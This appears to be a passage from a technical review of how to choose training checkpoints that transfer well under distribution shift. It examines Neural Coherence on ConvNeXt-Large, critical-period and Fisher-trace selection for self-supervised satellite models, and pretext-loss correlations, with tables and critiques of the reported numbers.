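*EvoLM* (2025) is relevant to what to do about any early peak. It compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens (word fragments) into a language model's 160-billion-token training run with separate models trained for only 20 or 40 billion tokens. The separate models did better on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. They had completed their learning-rate schedules, while the checkpoints came from the middle of a longer one.

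The same difference applies to the ResNet-50 in Deng's study. Its epoch-60 checkpoint came before the last drop in learning rate, which raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five points within ten epochs. A 60-epoch run with all its drops would therefore produce a different network from the one that had the best frozen features at epoch 60. A peak in the middle of a run is a reason to keep that checkpoint, but only weak evidence that a shorter run would be better.

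## A ConvNeXt training run tested on eight shifted datasets

Deng and colleagues showed most results only as plots and used fairly small networks. Guiroy and colleagues give exact selection gaps for a much larger network, trained once on ImageNet and tested on eight targets. Source validation picked the best checkpoint for four targets and one that was 1.2 to 2.7 points below the best for the other four. Guiroy and colleagues' proposed selection rule, Neural Coherence, recovered part of this loss using five unlabelled target images.

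The model, ConvNeXt-Large, is a convolutional network with about 200 million weights in more than 200 layers. Its design borrows several ideas from vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced the design, with 300 epochs of training on ImageNet. Guiroy and colleagues kept that recipe but trained for 600 epochs, which took nearly two weeks on 32 graphics processors.

Four of the targets share classes with ImageNet, so the team evaluated the network on them directly. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and the team used the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The team used linear probing for the other four targets, which have new classes: dishes (Food-101),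 plants and animals (iNaturalist), plants only (PlantNet-300K) and types of land use in satellite images (EuroSAT).

### Gaps on four targets

The last column gives the share of the selection gap that Neural Coherence closed. On Food-101, for example, it is $(43.80-41.72)/(44.45-41.72)$, or 76%.

| Target | Use of the checkpoint | Oracle (%) | Source validation (%) | Selection gap (points) | Neural Coherence (%) | Gap closed |
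|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Direct | 37.72 | 35.75 | 1.97 | 36.34 | 30% |
| ImageNet-R | Direct | 35.32 | 34.08 | 1.24 | 34.32 | 19% |
| Food-101 | Frozen features | 44.45 | 41.72 | 2.73 | 43.80 | 76% |
| iNaturalist | Frozen features | 21.40 | 19.46 | 1.94 | 21.13 | 86% |
| ImageNet-A | Direct | 14.58 | 14.58 | 0 | 14.45 | – |
| ObjectNet | Direct | 36.55 | 36.55 | 0 | 36.51 | – |
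| PlantNet-300K | Frozen features | 35.08 | 35.08 | 0 | 35.08 | – |
| EuroSAT | Frozen features | 74.87 | 74.87 | 0 | 74.53 | – |

The paper's text puts the share for iNaturalist at 82%, but its own scores give 1.67 out of 1.94 points, or 86%.

The table is not evidence that source validation fails half the time, because Guiroy and colleagues deliberately included both targets where it does well and targets where it does badly. They argue that testing only on targets where it does badly would be unsound, because a rule that always stopped earlier would look good. A different choice of eight targets could have produced two gaps or seven. Neural Coherence's average advantage of 0.5 points over source validation also depends on the mix of targets.

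The winner's curse cannot explain the four gaps, the smallest of which is 1.24 points. With 25,000 test images and accuracy near 40%, a score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gaps are modest in points, but they range from 3.5% of the oracle score on ImageNet-R to 9% on iNaturalist.

No obvious feature separates the targets with a gap from those without one. Among the four that share classes with ImageNet, the drawings and renditions have a gap and the photographs do not, perhaps because late training tunes the model to photographic details that drawings lack. The targets with new classes show no such pattern. Satellite images look the least like ImageNet but have no gap. iNaturalist and PlantNet-300K both contain photographs of plants, but only iNaturalist has a gap.

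### How Neural Coherence picks a checkpoint

The method assumes that as long as training on the source still helps on the target, the network's responses to source and target images change in similar ways. Once the network starts to specialise in the source and get worse on the target, the two sets of responses should start to move in opposite directions. The method tries to find that point without any target labels.

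It starts by running the source validation images and a few unlabelled target images through every checkpoint and recording what each layer outputs. For one image, a layer outputs a list of $D$ numbers, $z_1,\dots,z_D$, called activations. Four statistics summarise them:

$$\hat m_1 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i], \qquad \hat m_2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]^2,$$

$$\hat m_3 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i^2], \qquad \hat m_4 = \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j].$$

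Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Suppose a layer has two features, and two images give it the activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each feature averages 2, so $\hat m_1 = 2$ and $\hat m_2 = 4$. The average squared activation is $\hat m_3 = 5$, and the average product of the two features is $\hat m_4 = 3$. Combinations of the four give familiar quantities, such as the average variance of a feature, $\hat m_3 - \hat m_2$, which is 1 here. Guiroy and colleagues leave out statistics with higher powers because five images are too few to estimate them.

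Each statistic traces a path over the checkpoints. For layer $l$ and statistic $k$, write $\psi^S_{l,k}(t)$ for its value at checkpoint $t$ on source images and $\psi^T_{l,k}(t)$ for its value on target images. In a network with more than 200 layers, this gives over 800 pairs of paths. The coherence of a pair between checkpoints $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{l,k}(i,j) = \frac{j-i}{\tau}\;\underset{i\le t\le j}{\mathrm{Corr}}\big(\psi^S_{l,k}(t),\,\psi^T_{l,k}(t)\big),$$

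where $\tau$ is the checkpoint that source validation picks, numbering from 0. The correlation is positive when the two paths rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The factor in front gives more weight to longer stretches of training.

The rule then looks for the checkpoint that best separates a coherent stretch from a divergent one:

$$t^*_{l,k} = \arg\max_{t}\big[\,d_{l,k}(0,t) - d_{l,k}(t,\tau)\,\big].$$

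Suppose $\tau = 10$ and the source path rises steadily, while the target path rises until checkpoint 6 and then falls at the same rate. Splitting at 6 gives $0.6\times 1 - 0.4\times(-1) = 1$, the highest possible value. Splitting at 8 gives 0.89, because the part before the split then includes two steps in which the paths move in opposite directions. If the paths never diverge, the best split is at $\tau$, and the rule selects the same checkpoint as source validation.

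In a small network, the rule uses the one layer and statistic with the highest value. In ConvNeXt-Large, every layer proposes a checkpoint $t^*_l$, taken from its best statistic, and the final choice is a weighted average:

$$t^* = \sum_l \alpha_l\, t^*_l, \qquad \alpha_l = \frac{\delta_l}{\sum_{l'} \delta_{l'}}, \qquad \delta_l = \max_{t,k}\big[-d_{l,k}(t,\tau)\big].$$

The quantity $\delta_l$ measures how strongly the layer's source and target paths diverge. If one layer has $\delta_l = 0.4$ and candidate epoch 300, and another has $\delta_l = 0.1$ and candidate epoch 500, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the rule selects the weighted average, epoch 340.

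The weighting made a large difference. The unweighted version, called activation-based early stopping, scored below source validation on all eight ConvNeXt targets, by 1.4 to 11.4 points. This is probably a form of the winner's curse, because with 800 pairs of noisy paths based on five images, the most striking divergence is often due to chance. Averaging over many layers cancels much of that noise. In a separate test on Food-101 with 20 unlabelled images, the unweighted rule picked checkpoints scattered across the run, while the weighted rule picked ones close to the best.

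Averaging could also produce a good result regardless of what the activations contained. If the weighted average always fell a little before the source validation peak, it would gain on the targets that peak early and lose only slightly on the rest. A rule that always picks the checkpoint a fixed number of epochs before that peak would be a good check, but Guiroy and colleagues do not include one. The PlantNet-300K result counts against this explanation, however. Neural Coherence matched the oracle score on that target with no variation between trials, so it did not simply stop early on every target.

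### The earlier few-shot experiments

The method grew out of work on few-shot learning, where a network learns new classes from a handful of examples. In *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on many tasks. In each task, the network had to tell five classes apart after seeing one labelled image of each, so guessing would score 20%. For source validation, they used tasks built from held-out classes of the source dataset.

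They compared three training algorithms. MAML learns starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. A prototypical network averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the nearest average. A matching network compares a new image with each labelled example. The source datasets were birds, aircraft, flowers, handwritten characters (Omniglot), quick drawings (Quickdraw) and a small version of ImageNet (mini-ImageNet), and the targets came from the same benchmark collection. They trained each combination three times and drew 50 different sets of five target images to choose a checkpoint.

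They began with a single measure, the average inner product between the final-layer features of different images. In some experiments it rose and fell with target accuracy. In others accuracy was best where the measure was lowest, or the measure followed accuracy only at an earlier layer, so the rule searches all the layers and several statistics. It compares the directions of the paths rather than the distance between them because, when a network trained on birds had to recognise handwritten characters, its source and target paths moved closer together at the start of training while its target accuracy was falling.

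The table gives the results for a four-layer network, averaged over all source and target datasets, and for a ResNet-18 trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on Omniglot.

| Network and algorithm | Oracle (%) | Source validation (%) | Activation-based early stopping (%) | Selection gap (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, MAML | 41.11 | 39.01 | 40.51 | 2.10 | 71% |
| Four layers, prototypical | 38.13 | 36.87 | 37.35 | 1.26 | 38% |
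| Four layers, matching | 43.19 | 41.78 | 42.09 | 1.41 | 22% |
| ResNet-18, MAML | 55.93 | 52.38 | 55.40 | 3.55 | 85% |
| ResNet-18, prototypical | 66.86 | 61.36 | 62.50 | 5.50 | 21% |
| ResNet-18, matching | 64.93 | 57.30 | 62.88 | 7.63 | 73% |

Across all the four-layer experiments, the rule closed 47.8% of the gap on average, but the average gap was only 1.6 points, so the rule gained about 0.8 points. It closed 69.2% of the gap where source validation scored less than 95% of the oracle score, and 14.5% elsewhere. Telling these cases apart requires the oracle score, so nobody can know in advance which one applies.

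The 2025 paper reprints these few-shot scores as results for Neural Coherence, on the grounds that activation-based early stopping is one version of it. The reprinted scores are therefore not independent confirmation of the earlier ones. The main evidence for the weighted rule used on ConvNeXt-Large comes from the eight target datasets.

In the 2022 experiments, too, no single earlier checkpoint would have suited every target. For a fixed source dataset, the best stopping time varied across targets, with a standard deviation of 39% of the source validation stopping time for MAML, 30% for prototypical networks and 21% for matching networks. Some targets peaked very early and others close to the source validation peak. The team also tried stopping at the point where a different shifted dataset peaked, as someone might do if they had labels for another dataset but not for their own target. For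 two of the three algorithms, this did worse on average than choosing when to stop using five unlabelled images from the actual target.

Guiroy and colleagues later applied the same idea to choosing training data. For each of five target datasets, they chose which of the other four to pre-train on. Source validation is a weak baseline here, since an easy dataset produces a high validation score whatever the network has learned. Neural Coherence matched or beat it on all five targets, but two of its listed accuracies are inconsistent with how often it picked the best dataset. With mini-ImageNet as the target, Neural Coherence picked the best dataset in 88% of trials, and that dataset gave 46.1% accuracy. Even if every other trial had scored at chance, the average would be about 43%, yet the paper lists 35.5%. With traffic signs as the target, the same calculation gives at least 49.7%, but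 the paper lists 41.4%. The errors may be in the selection rates or the accuracies, so these results are weak support for the method.

### Comparison with labelled target images

Another way to choose a checkpoint is to test each one on a few labelled target images. Guiroy and colleagues compared this with Neural Coherence, using between 1 and 20 images. On all four targets in the comparison, Neural Coherence with one unlabelled image beat selection with 20 labelled ones.

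The labelled baseline is a weak one. With five images, accuracy can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so many checkpoints tie and the choice among them is close to arbitrary. With 20 images, the scores are still far too coarse. Suppose one checkpoint is 2 points better than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the images. The measured difference then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.02^2}{n}},$$

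which is 7 points for $n = 20$. Bringing it down to 1 point would take about 1,000 labelled images. No method that only counts correct answers on 20 images could find gaps of the size in the ConvNeXt table.

Most of Neural Coherence's lead over selection with five labelled images comes from source validation, which it uses to set the end of its search. On ImageNet-Sketch, the checkpoint selected with five labelled images scored 30.96%. Source validation beat that by 4.8 points and Neural Coherence by 5.4. On ImageNet-R, the leads were 5.5 and 5.7 points. Neural Coherence also uses five unlabelled images, which added between 0.2 and 2.1 points over source validation on the targets where it was ahead. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, source validation was slightly ahead.

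A stronger baseline, which the paper does not test, would combine source validation with the labelled images. It could start from the checkpoint chosen by source validation and switch to a neighbouring checkpoint only if that one did clearly better on the labelled images. It could also score checkpoints by the probability they give to the correct class, which changes more smoothly than the number of correct answers.

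The other baselines are even weaker. NCE, one of the transferability scores that failed on Deng's runs, picked a checkpoint with 0.92% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and a similar score called PARC picked one with 0.07% on iNaturalist. Such checkpoints must come from the very start of training, and anyone using these scores in practice would have excluded them. In their few-shot work, Guiroy and colleagues also tried training a new classifier on the five target images and stopping where its loss on those same images was lowest. This made the selection gap 54% larger than under source validation. Some other selection rules, such as *TopoGeoScore* (2026), use no target images.

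### Whether the target can peak after the source

Neural Coherence is limited to checkpoints up to the one selected by source validation. This assumes that target accuracy peaks no later than source accuracy. The evidence comes from the few-shot experiments, in which the team plotted target accuracy over training for three algorithms, two source datasets and several targets, and found no target on which accuracy peaked later.

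Those were mostly four-layer networks, and there are reasons to doubt that the assumption holds generally. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned accuracy kept improving while ImageNet accuracy was nearly flat. When source accuracy is that flat, a small random fluctuation can decide which epoch scores highest, and target accuracy may keep improving after it. Overfitting on the source could also make source accuracy peak earlier, while target accuracy is still improving. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports that ConvNeXt-Large, trained on ImageNet alone for 300 epochs, overfit so much that its final weights were significantly less accurate than a running average of its weights. In a 600-epoch run, source accuracy may well peak some way before the end, and the rule would ignore the many checkpoints after that peak.

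The four zeros in the ConvNeXt table also need an explanation. Late checkpoints of one run are usually so close in accuracy that noise alone should move the target peak by a checkpoint or two and leave a small gap. In Deng's Swin-T run, all five targets had a gap of at least 0.14 points. Four exact matches are possible if the saved checkpoints were far apart or the curves were very smooth. The zeros would also appear if the comparison had stopped at the source peak and missed later target peaks. Guiroy and colleagues define the oracle as the best of all the trained checkpoints, which counts against that last explanation. But they describe these four targets only as not peaking before the source, which would also be true of a target that peaked after it.

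If a target peaks late, Neural Coherence does no worse than source validation as long as it stops at the source peak. The risk is stopping much too early. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a CIFAR run in which the last checkpoint, from epoch 199, was the best under shift, with 89.75% accuracy. A rule based on a different geometric measure chose epoch 60, which scored 71.25%. Few of the gaps from source validation in this section are close to that 18.5-point loss. This favors a rule that falls back on source validation when its evidence is weak, as Neural Coherence does.

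### Low accuracies

Several of the ConvNeXt scores are much lower than published results for similar or smaller networks. The table compares the oracle checkpoint with those results. ConvNeXt-Base is a smaller version of the same design, and ResNet-50 is much smaller and older.

| Target | Oracle checkpoint of this run (%) | Published result (%) | Network and source of the published result |
|---|---|---|---|
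| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.72 | 38.2 | ConvNeXt-Base, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* |
| ImageNet-R | 35.32 | 51.3 | ConvNeXt-Base, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* |
| ImageNet-A | 14.58 | 36.7 | ConvNeXt-Base, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* |
| Food-101, frozen features | 44.45 | 74.1 | ResNet-50, Kornblith and colleagues |

The same shortfall appears on EuroSAT, where this run reaches 74.87% and the linear probes collected in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reach about 97%.

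The scoring method may explain why the results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are lower than the published ones. Each dataset covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and researchers normally let the network choose only among those 200. Letting it choose among all 1,000 would lower its score. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so the scoring method would not affect it, and the score there is close to the published one. If this is the explanation, the comparison between checkpoints is still fair, but on a harder version of the test.

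The low scores on frozen features are more worrying. Guiroy and colleagues trained the new classifiers to convergence but otherwise followed the ConvNeXt recipe for fine-tuning. Its learning rate of 0.00005 suits small corrections to weights that already work. A new classifier starting from random weights would learn slowly at that rate and might stop short of its best performance. As with Deng's classifiers, the shortfall might be larger for some checkpoints than others, so some of the 2.73-point gap on Food-101 could come from the classifier's settings. Tuning the classifier separately for each checkpoint would show whether it does.

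This doubt does not apply to ImageNet-Sketch, where the team did not train a new classifier and the absolute score looks normal. Its 1.97-point gap is the most reliable of the four. The network's accuracy on drawings began to fall while its source accuracy was still rising, so it was losing effective robustness.

### One run and one masked autoencoder

All eight gaps come from a single training run. The paper's margins of error, 0.06 points or less for Neural Coherence, measure how much the result varies with the choice of the five target images, over 250 draws for the targets that share ImageNet's classes. They do not measure variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might move the peaks by many epochs or create a gap for a target that had none. The few-shot experiments are better in this respect because they use three runs for each combination.

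The long run may also have widened the gaps, since doubling the standard 300 epochs gives a large network more time to fit ImageNet's particular images. Repeating the experiment at 300 epochs would show whether accuracy on Food-101 and ImageNet-Sketch still peaks before accuracy on the source data, but it would take about another week on 32 processors.

Guiroy and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet as a masked autoencoder. For this model, source validation means choosing the checkpoint with the lowest reconstruction loss on held-out images. That loss fell throughout training, so source validation favoured the end of the run, but accuracy on EuroSAT peaked near epoch 750. Neural Coherence stopped close to that peak. The paper shows this only as a plot, for one network and one target, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

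EuroSAT therefore has a gap with the masked autoencoder and none with ConvNeXt-Large, although ImageNet was the source for both. The networks differ in design, training task and length of training, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. It does show that the gap depends on more than the pair of datasets. The reconstruction loss probably contributes, because it can keep improving as the network gets better at filling in fine detail that may not help to tell a forest from a motorway. ConvNeXt-Large was trained on labels, and its source score at least measured classification. Pre-training on satellite images would reduce the difference between source and target, but reconstruction loss would still not measure classification accuracy.

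## Self-supervised training on satellite images

Guiroy's masked autoencoder, pre-trained on ImageNet, performed best on satellite images well before its reconstruction loss stopped falling. *Understanding the Learning Phases in Self-Supervised Learning via Critical Periods* (ICLR 2026) reports that the problem remains when networks are pre-trained on satellite images without labels. Checkpoints from the middle of training could transfer better to other data, while further training mainly helped on the source data. The paper also proposes a way to find the better checkpoint without labels, based on an idea from research on how early experience shapes animal vision.

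### Source gains and target losses

The design and scores come from Papernotes, a website of machine-written paper summaries. Such summaries can contain wrong numbers, and these figures are unverified.

The source data were the colour images of fMoW (Functional Map of the World), a large collection of satellite photographs labelled by the use of the building or land they show. The team pre-trained for 1,000 epochs with each of four self-supervised methods and saved a checkpoint every 50 epochs:

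- SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar features and different images different features.
- VICReg also matches two altered copies, but never contrasts one image with another. It prevents the network from giving every image the same features by requiring each feature to vary across images and to overlap little with the others.
- DINO trains a network to match the output of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's.
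- MAE, the masked autoencoder, reconstructs hidden patches.

There were three targets. fMoW-WILDS splits fMoW images by year, so models are tested on later years than they were trained on. EuroSAT covers ten types of land use at a much coarser resolution. EuroSAT-Spatial uses the same images as EuroSAT but takes its training and test sets from different places.

With all four methods, accuracy on fMoW rose throughout pre-training, while accuracy on the targets peaked partway and then fell. The fall came later with SimCLR. For a ResNet-50 trained with VICReg, the table compares the last checkpoint with the one selected by the team's label-free rule. Scores are means of three runs.

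| Test data | Last checkpoint (%) | Selected checkpoint (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW (source) | 62.1 | 61.0 | −1.1 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 34.1 | 43.0 | +8.9 |
| EuroSAT | 91.7 | 93.1 | +1.4 |
| EuroSAT-Spatial | 89.4 | 91.2 | +1.8 |

The oracle checkpoint scores at least as well as the selected one, so the last checkpoint's selection gap on fMoW-WILDS is at least 8.9 points. Choosing by labelled accuracy on fMoW would not have helped, because that accuracy was highest at the end of training. On the two EuroSAT targets, the selected checkpoint makes about 17% fewer errors than the last one.

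The 8.9-point gap is the figure that most needs checking. It is hard to reconcile with *Accuracy on the Line*, in which checkpoints' accuracy on later years of the same satellite collection rose closely in line with their source accuracy. On that pattern, a checkpoint that gains 1.1 points on the source should not lose 8.9 on the target. Miller and colleagues' models learned from labels, and self-supervised pre-training may behave differently. But the self-supervised models were fine-tuned, at least for the fMoW scores, and fine-tuning usually shrinks the differences between checkpoints. If 34.1% and 43.0% are scores for the worst region, the usual measure on this dataset, they also rest on only part of the test images and could easily shift by a few points.

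The three targets also provide fewer than three independent tests. The two EuroSAT targets use the same images, and fMoW-WILDS comes from the same collection as the source data. Unless the team left the later years out of pre-training, the network had already trained on unlabeled images from those years.

### Critical periods in kittens and networks

A critical period is a stage early in life when a temporary loss of sensory input does permanent damage. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered can end up with poor vision in that eye, and the same can happen to children whose cataracts go untreated. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for similar periods in artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*.

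Researchers trained small convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again. The number of epochs on blurred images varied, but every network then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs. Networks that saw blurred images beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with networks trained only on sharp images, and their final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs and began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late.

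The lasting damage depended on the type of disturbance. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused none. Replacing the images with white noise caused some, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that images have no fine detail.

Pre-training can therefore hurt transfer even when source and target are as close as blurred and sharp versions of the same pictures. However, the experiment compares good source data with bad. It does not test whether a network can train too long on good data, which is the question in the satellite study.

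### Noise at different times

The satellite team adapted this experiment to training without labels. They disturbed the images with Gaussian noise for 5, 30 or 50 epochs, starting at epoch 0, 450 or 750, and then continued with clean images until epoch 1,000. In outline, the damage is

$$S(t_0) = \Phi_{\text{clean}} - \Phi_{t_0},$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a later task, first for an undisturbed run and then for a run with noise starting at epoch $t_0$.

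Noise in the first 50 epochs did much more lasting damage than the same noise later, even though the network then had 950 clean epochs in which to recover, compared with only 200 when the noise began at epoch 750.

The noise test supports the existence of an early critical period, but its three starting points can't show when that period ends. The results would look much the same whether it ended at epoch 60 or epoch 440. The team therefore relied on a second measurement to look for the checkpoint that marks its end.

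### The trace of the Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the average change in the output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. It has one row and one column for each weight, which is far too large to store, so researchers use its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

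$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\Big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The trace of the Fisher information matrix can be estimated by drawing an answer for an image from the network's own probabilities, squaring the length of the gradient of that answer's log probability with respect to the weights, and averaging over many images and answers.

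For a two-class classifier with a single weight $w$, which gives the first class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the trace is $p(1-p)$. It falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A network's trace can therefore fall just because the network has become more confident.

Achille and colleagues found that the trace rose sharply early in ordinary training and began to fall when accuracy was still improving, but only slowly. Sensitivity to blur closely followed the trace. They read the rise as a stage when the network forms strong connections and the fall as a stage when it discards what it doesn't need. Once the second stage is over, the network can no longer reorganise itself if the data change.

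A self-supervised network has no labels to predict, so the satellite team took $y$ from the pretext task. For a contrastive method, $y$ can state which images are copies of the same original, and for a masked autoencoder it can be the hidden patches. The trace again rose, peaked, fell and settled. The team treats the point where it settles as the end of the critical period, and the selection rule has three steps:

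1. Track the trace over the course of pre-training.
2. Find where it stops falling and stays roughly level.
3. Keep the saved checkpoint closest to that point.

This procedure uses no source or target labels and needs little computation beyond the training run. The gains in the table are therefore free of the winner's curse, provided the team chose the stopping point without looking at the target scores. The team judged by eye where the curve levels off, so seeing those scores could have influenced the choice.

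An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the trace falls as follows.

| Epoch | Trace | Change since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.40 | |
| 300 | 5.50 | −14% |
| 350 | 5.00 | −9% |
| 400 | 4.70 | −6% |
| 450 | 4.55 | −3% |
| 500 | 4.45 | −2% |

The rule selects epoch 350 if "settled" means a change of less than 10%, and epoch 450 if it means less than 5%. Both readings are reasonable. The choice hardly matters if target accuracy is flat between those epochs, but someone without target labels cannot check whether it is.

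Another weakness is the team's approximation of the trace. The formula draws $y$ from the network's own predictions, but the team used the gradient of the self-supervised loss, which depends on the correct answers. In the two-class example, if the correct answer is always the first class and $p = 0.9$, the true trace is 0.09, but the squared gradient of the loss is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$. VICReg, the method in the table, has no obvious $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ because its loss compares features across a whole batch of images, so the team was in effect tracking the size of the loss gradient. That may still be a useful signal, but it has less support from the theory behind Fisher information.

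### Restoring the early layers

The last checkpoint is more accurate on fMoW and the selected one is more accurate on the new targets, so neither is best for someone who needs both. The team found that the selected checkpoint's advantage on the targets was greatest in the early layers, while the last checkpoint's advantage on fMoW was mostly in the later ones. This fits the idea that early layers hold general visual features, which long training gradually adapts to the pretext task. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* describes a similar late phase in supervised training, in which a layer's output preserves less and less of the input image.

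Their remedy uses distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is the last checkpoint and the teacher is the selected one. While the student is fine-tuning on a downstream task, its loss is, in outline,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distil}} .$$

The second term penalises differences between the early-layer outputs of the two networks, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The later layers learn only from the task. Papernotes gives these scores for the VICReg network.

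| Test data | Selected checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint, early layers distilled (%) | Last checkpoint, all layers distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW (source) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 61.1 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 43.0 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| EuroSAT | 93.1 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| EuroSAT-Spatial | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

Distilling the early layers brought the network within 0.4 points of the last checkpoint's score on fMoW and above the teacher's scores on all three targets. Distilling every layer gave roughly the teacher's scores, as expected.

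The student beats its teacher by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so restoring the teacher's early features cannot fully explain the gain. The last checkpoint's later layers may make better use of those features. Or the extra term may stop the early layers from drifting during fine-tuning, in which case the last checkpoint's own early layers might have served as the teacher just as well. Papernotes lists no scores for that comparison. The method also needs both checkpoints, runs two networks during every fine-tuning job, and adds two settings, $\lambda$ and the number of layers that count as early.

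### Whether critical periods explain the peak

The evidence linking critical periods to transfer is that target accuracy peaked near the point where the trace settled. SimCLR's later peak adds a little support, since the team believes its critical period also ends later. This is still a correlation across four methods and one source dataset. And if a network loses its ability to change when the critical period ends, it is odd that its features keep changing enough to lower its score on fMoW-WILDS by 8.9 points. A small trace means the output is insensitive to small changes in the weights. The weights can still move a long way over several hundred epochs, but then that movement causes the drop, and the trace does not measure it.

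A better test would change the length of the critical period, for example through the learning rate, and see whether the target peak moves with it. In networks that recognise faces, *A critical period for developing face recognition* attributes the critical period to the learning rate, and partly repairs the damage with distillation. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, presents evidence that simple changes to the training settings can avoid critical periods altogether. Achille and colleagues still found a critical period, though a longer one, with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate is not the whole cause. But if the rate falls towards zero over 1,000 epochs, late noise will do less harm simply because the steps are smaller.

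In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) provide some independent support for using the trace as a timing signal. They used gradual unfreezing, which first trains only the top block of a network, then adds the blocks below it one at a time, every $k$ steps. They set $k$ with an algorithm that detects when the trace settles, and compared the result with ten random values of $k$. The algorithm's choice gave better target accuracy 83% of the time for networks trained from scratch and tested on corrupted images, and 90% of the time for a vision transformer fine-tuned on one DomainNet style and tested on the others. In the second case, accuracy was 37.86%, compared with 35.34% for standard training.

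Liu and Gurevych used their signal to decide when to change something early in training, whereas the satellite team used theirs to decide which checkpoint to keep. Liu and Gurevych also found that the trace's value early in training may not indicate how well a network will do under shift, and they describe their results as correlations. Still, their algorithm shows that a written rule can replace judgement by eye.

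The evidence for critical periods is less settled for self-supervised networks than for networks trained with labels. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) trained a transformer to reconstruct hidden patches of one view of a scene with the help of another view, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. Early disturbances harmed it much less than they harmed the same network trained with labels. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found no clear critical-period effects in speech models. The satellite team found early sensitivity with all four methods, including the masked autoencoder, so whether critical periods appear may depend on the disturbance and the data.

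Other work supports the narrower claim that longer pre-training can harm transfer, whatever the cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) showed in a simple mathematical model that pre-training can damage performance on a new task, depending on how long it lasts and how the two tasks relate. *EMP-SSL* (2023) found that its method, which needs only a few epochs, transferred better between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than standard methods trained for 1,000 epochs. The methods differ in more than training length, though, so this is weak evidence about when to stop. In segmentation, *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-Supervised Learning* reports that longer training reduced performance across sixteen methods.

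### Pretext loss across 395 satellite models

The largest study of self-supervised training on satellite data, *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026), concerns a simpler signal, the pretext loss. They pre-trained 395 models with Barlow Twins, which, like VICReg, matches two versions of an input while reducing the overlap between features. Each input was a year of satellite measurements of one ten-metre square of ground. They compared each model's loss on held-out squares with its average score on 15 downstream tasks.

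Lower loss went with better downstream scores, but the correlation was only −0.18, so loss accounted for about 3% of the variation. The models had between 7 million and 278 million encoder weights and trained on between 30,000 and 3.2 billion squares, so a narrow range of models does not explain the weak correlation. Ball and colleagues estimate that choosing models by loss takes two to five times as much computing to reach the same downstream score as choosing them by downstream results. They suggest that the network can lower its loss by learning to ignore differences that don't matter for any downstream task.

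These are separate models of different sizes, so the correlation doesn't measure the selection gap within one run. It does weaken the case for choosing a satellite checkpoint by its pretext loss. The Fisher trace is computed from the gradient of the same loss rather than its value, so a low correlation for the loss doesn't imply a low correlation for the trace.

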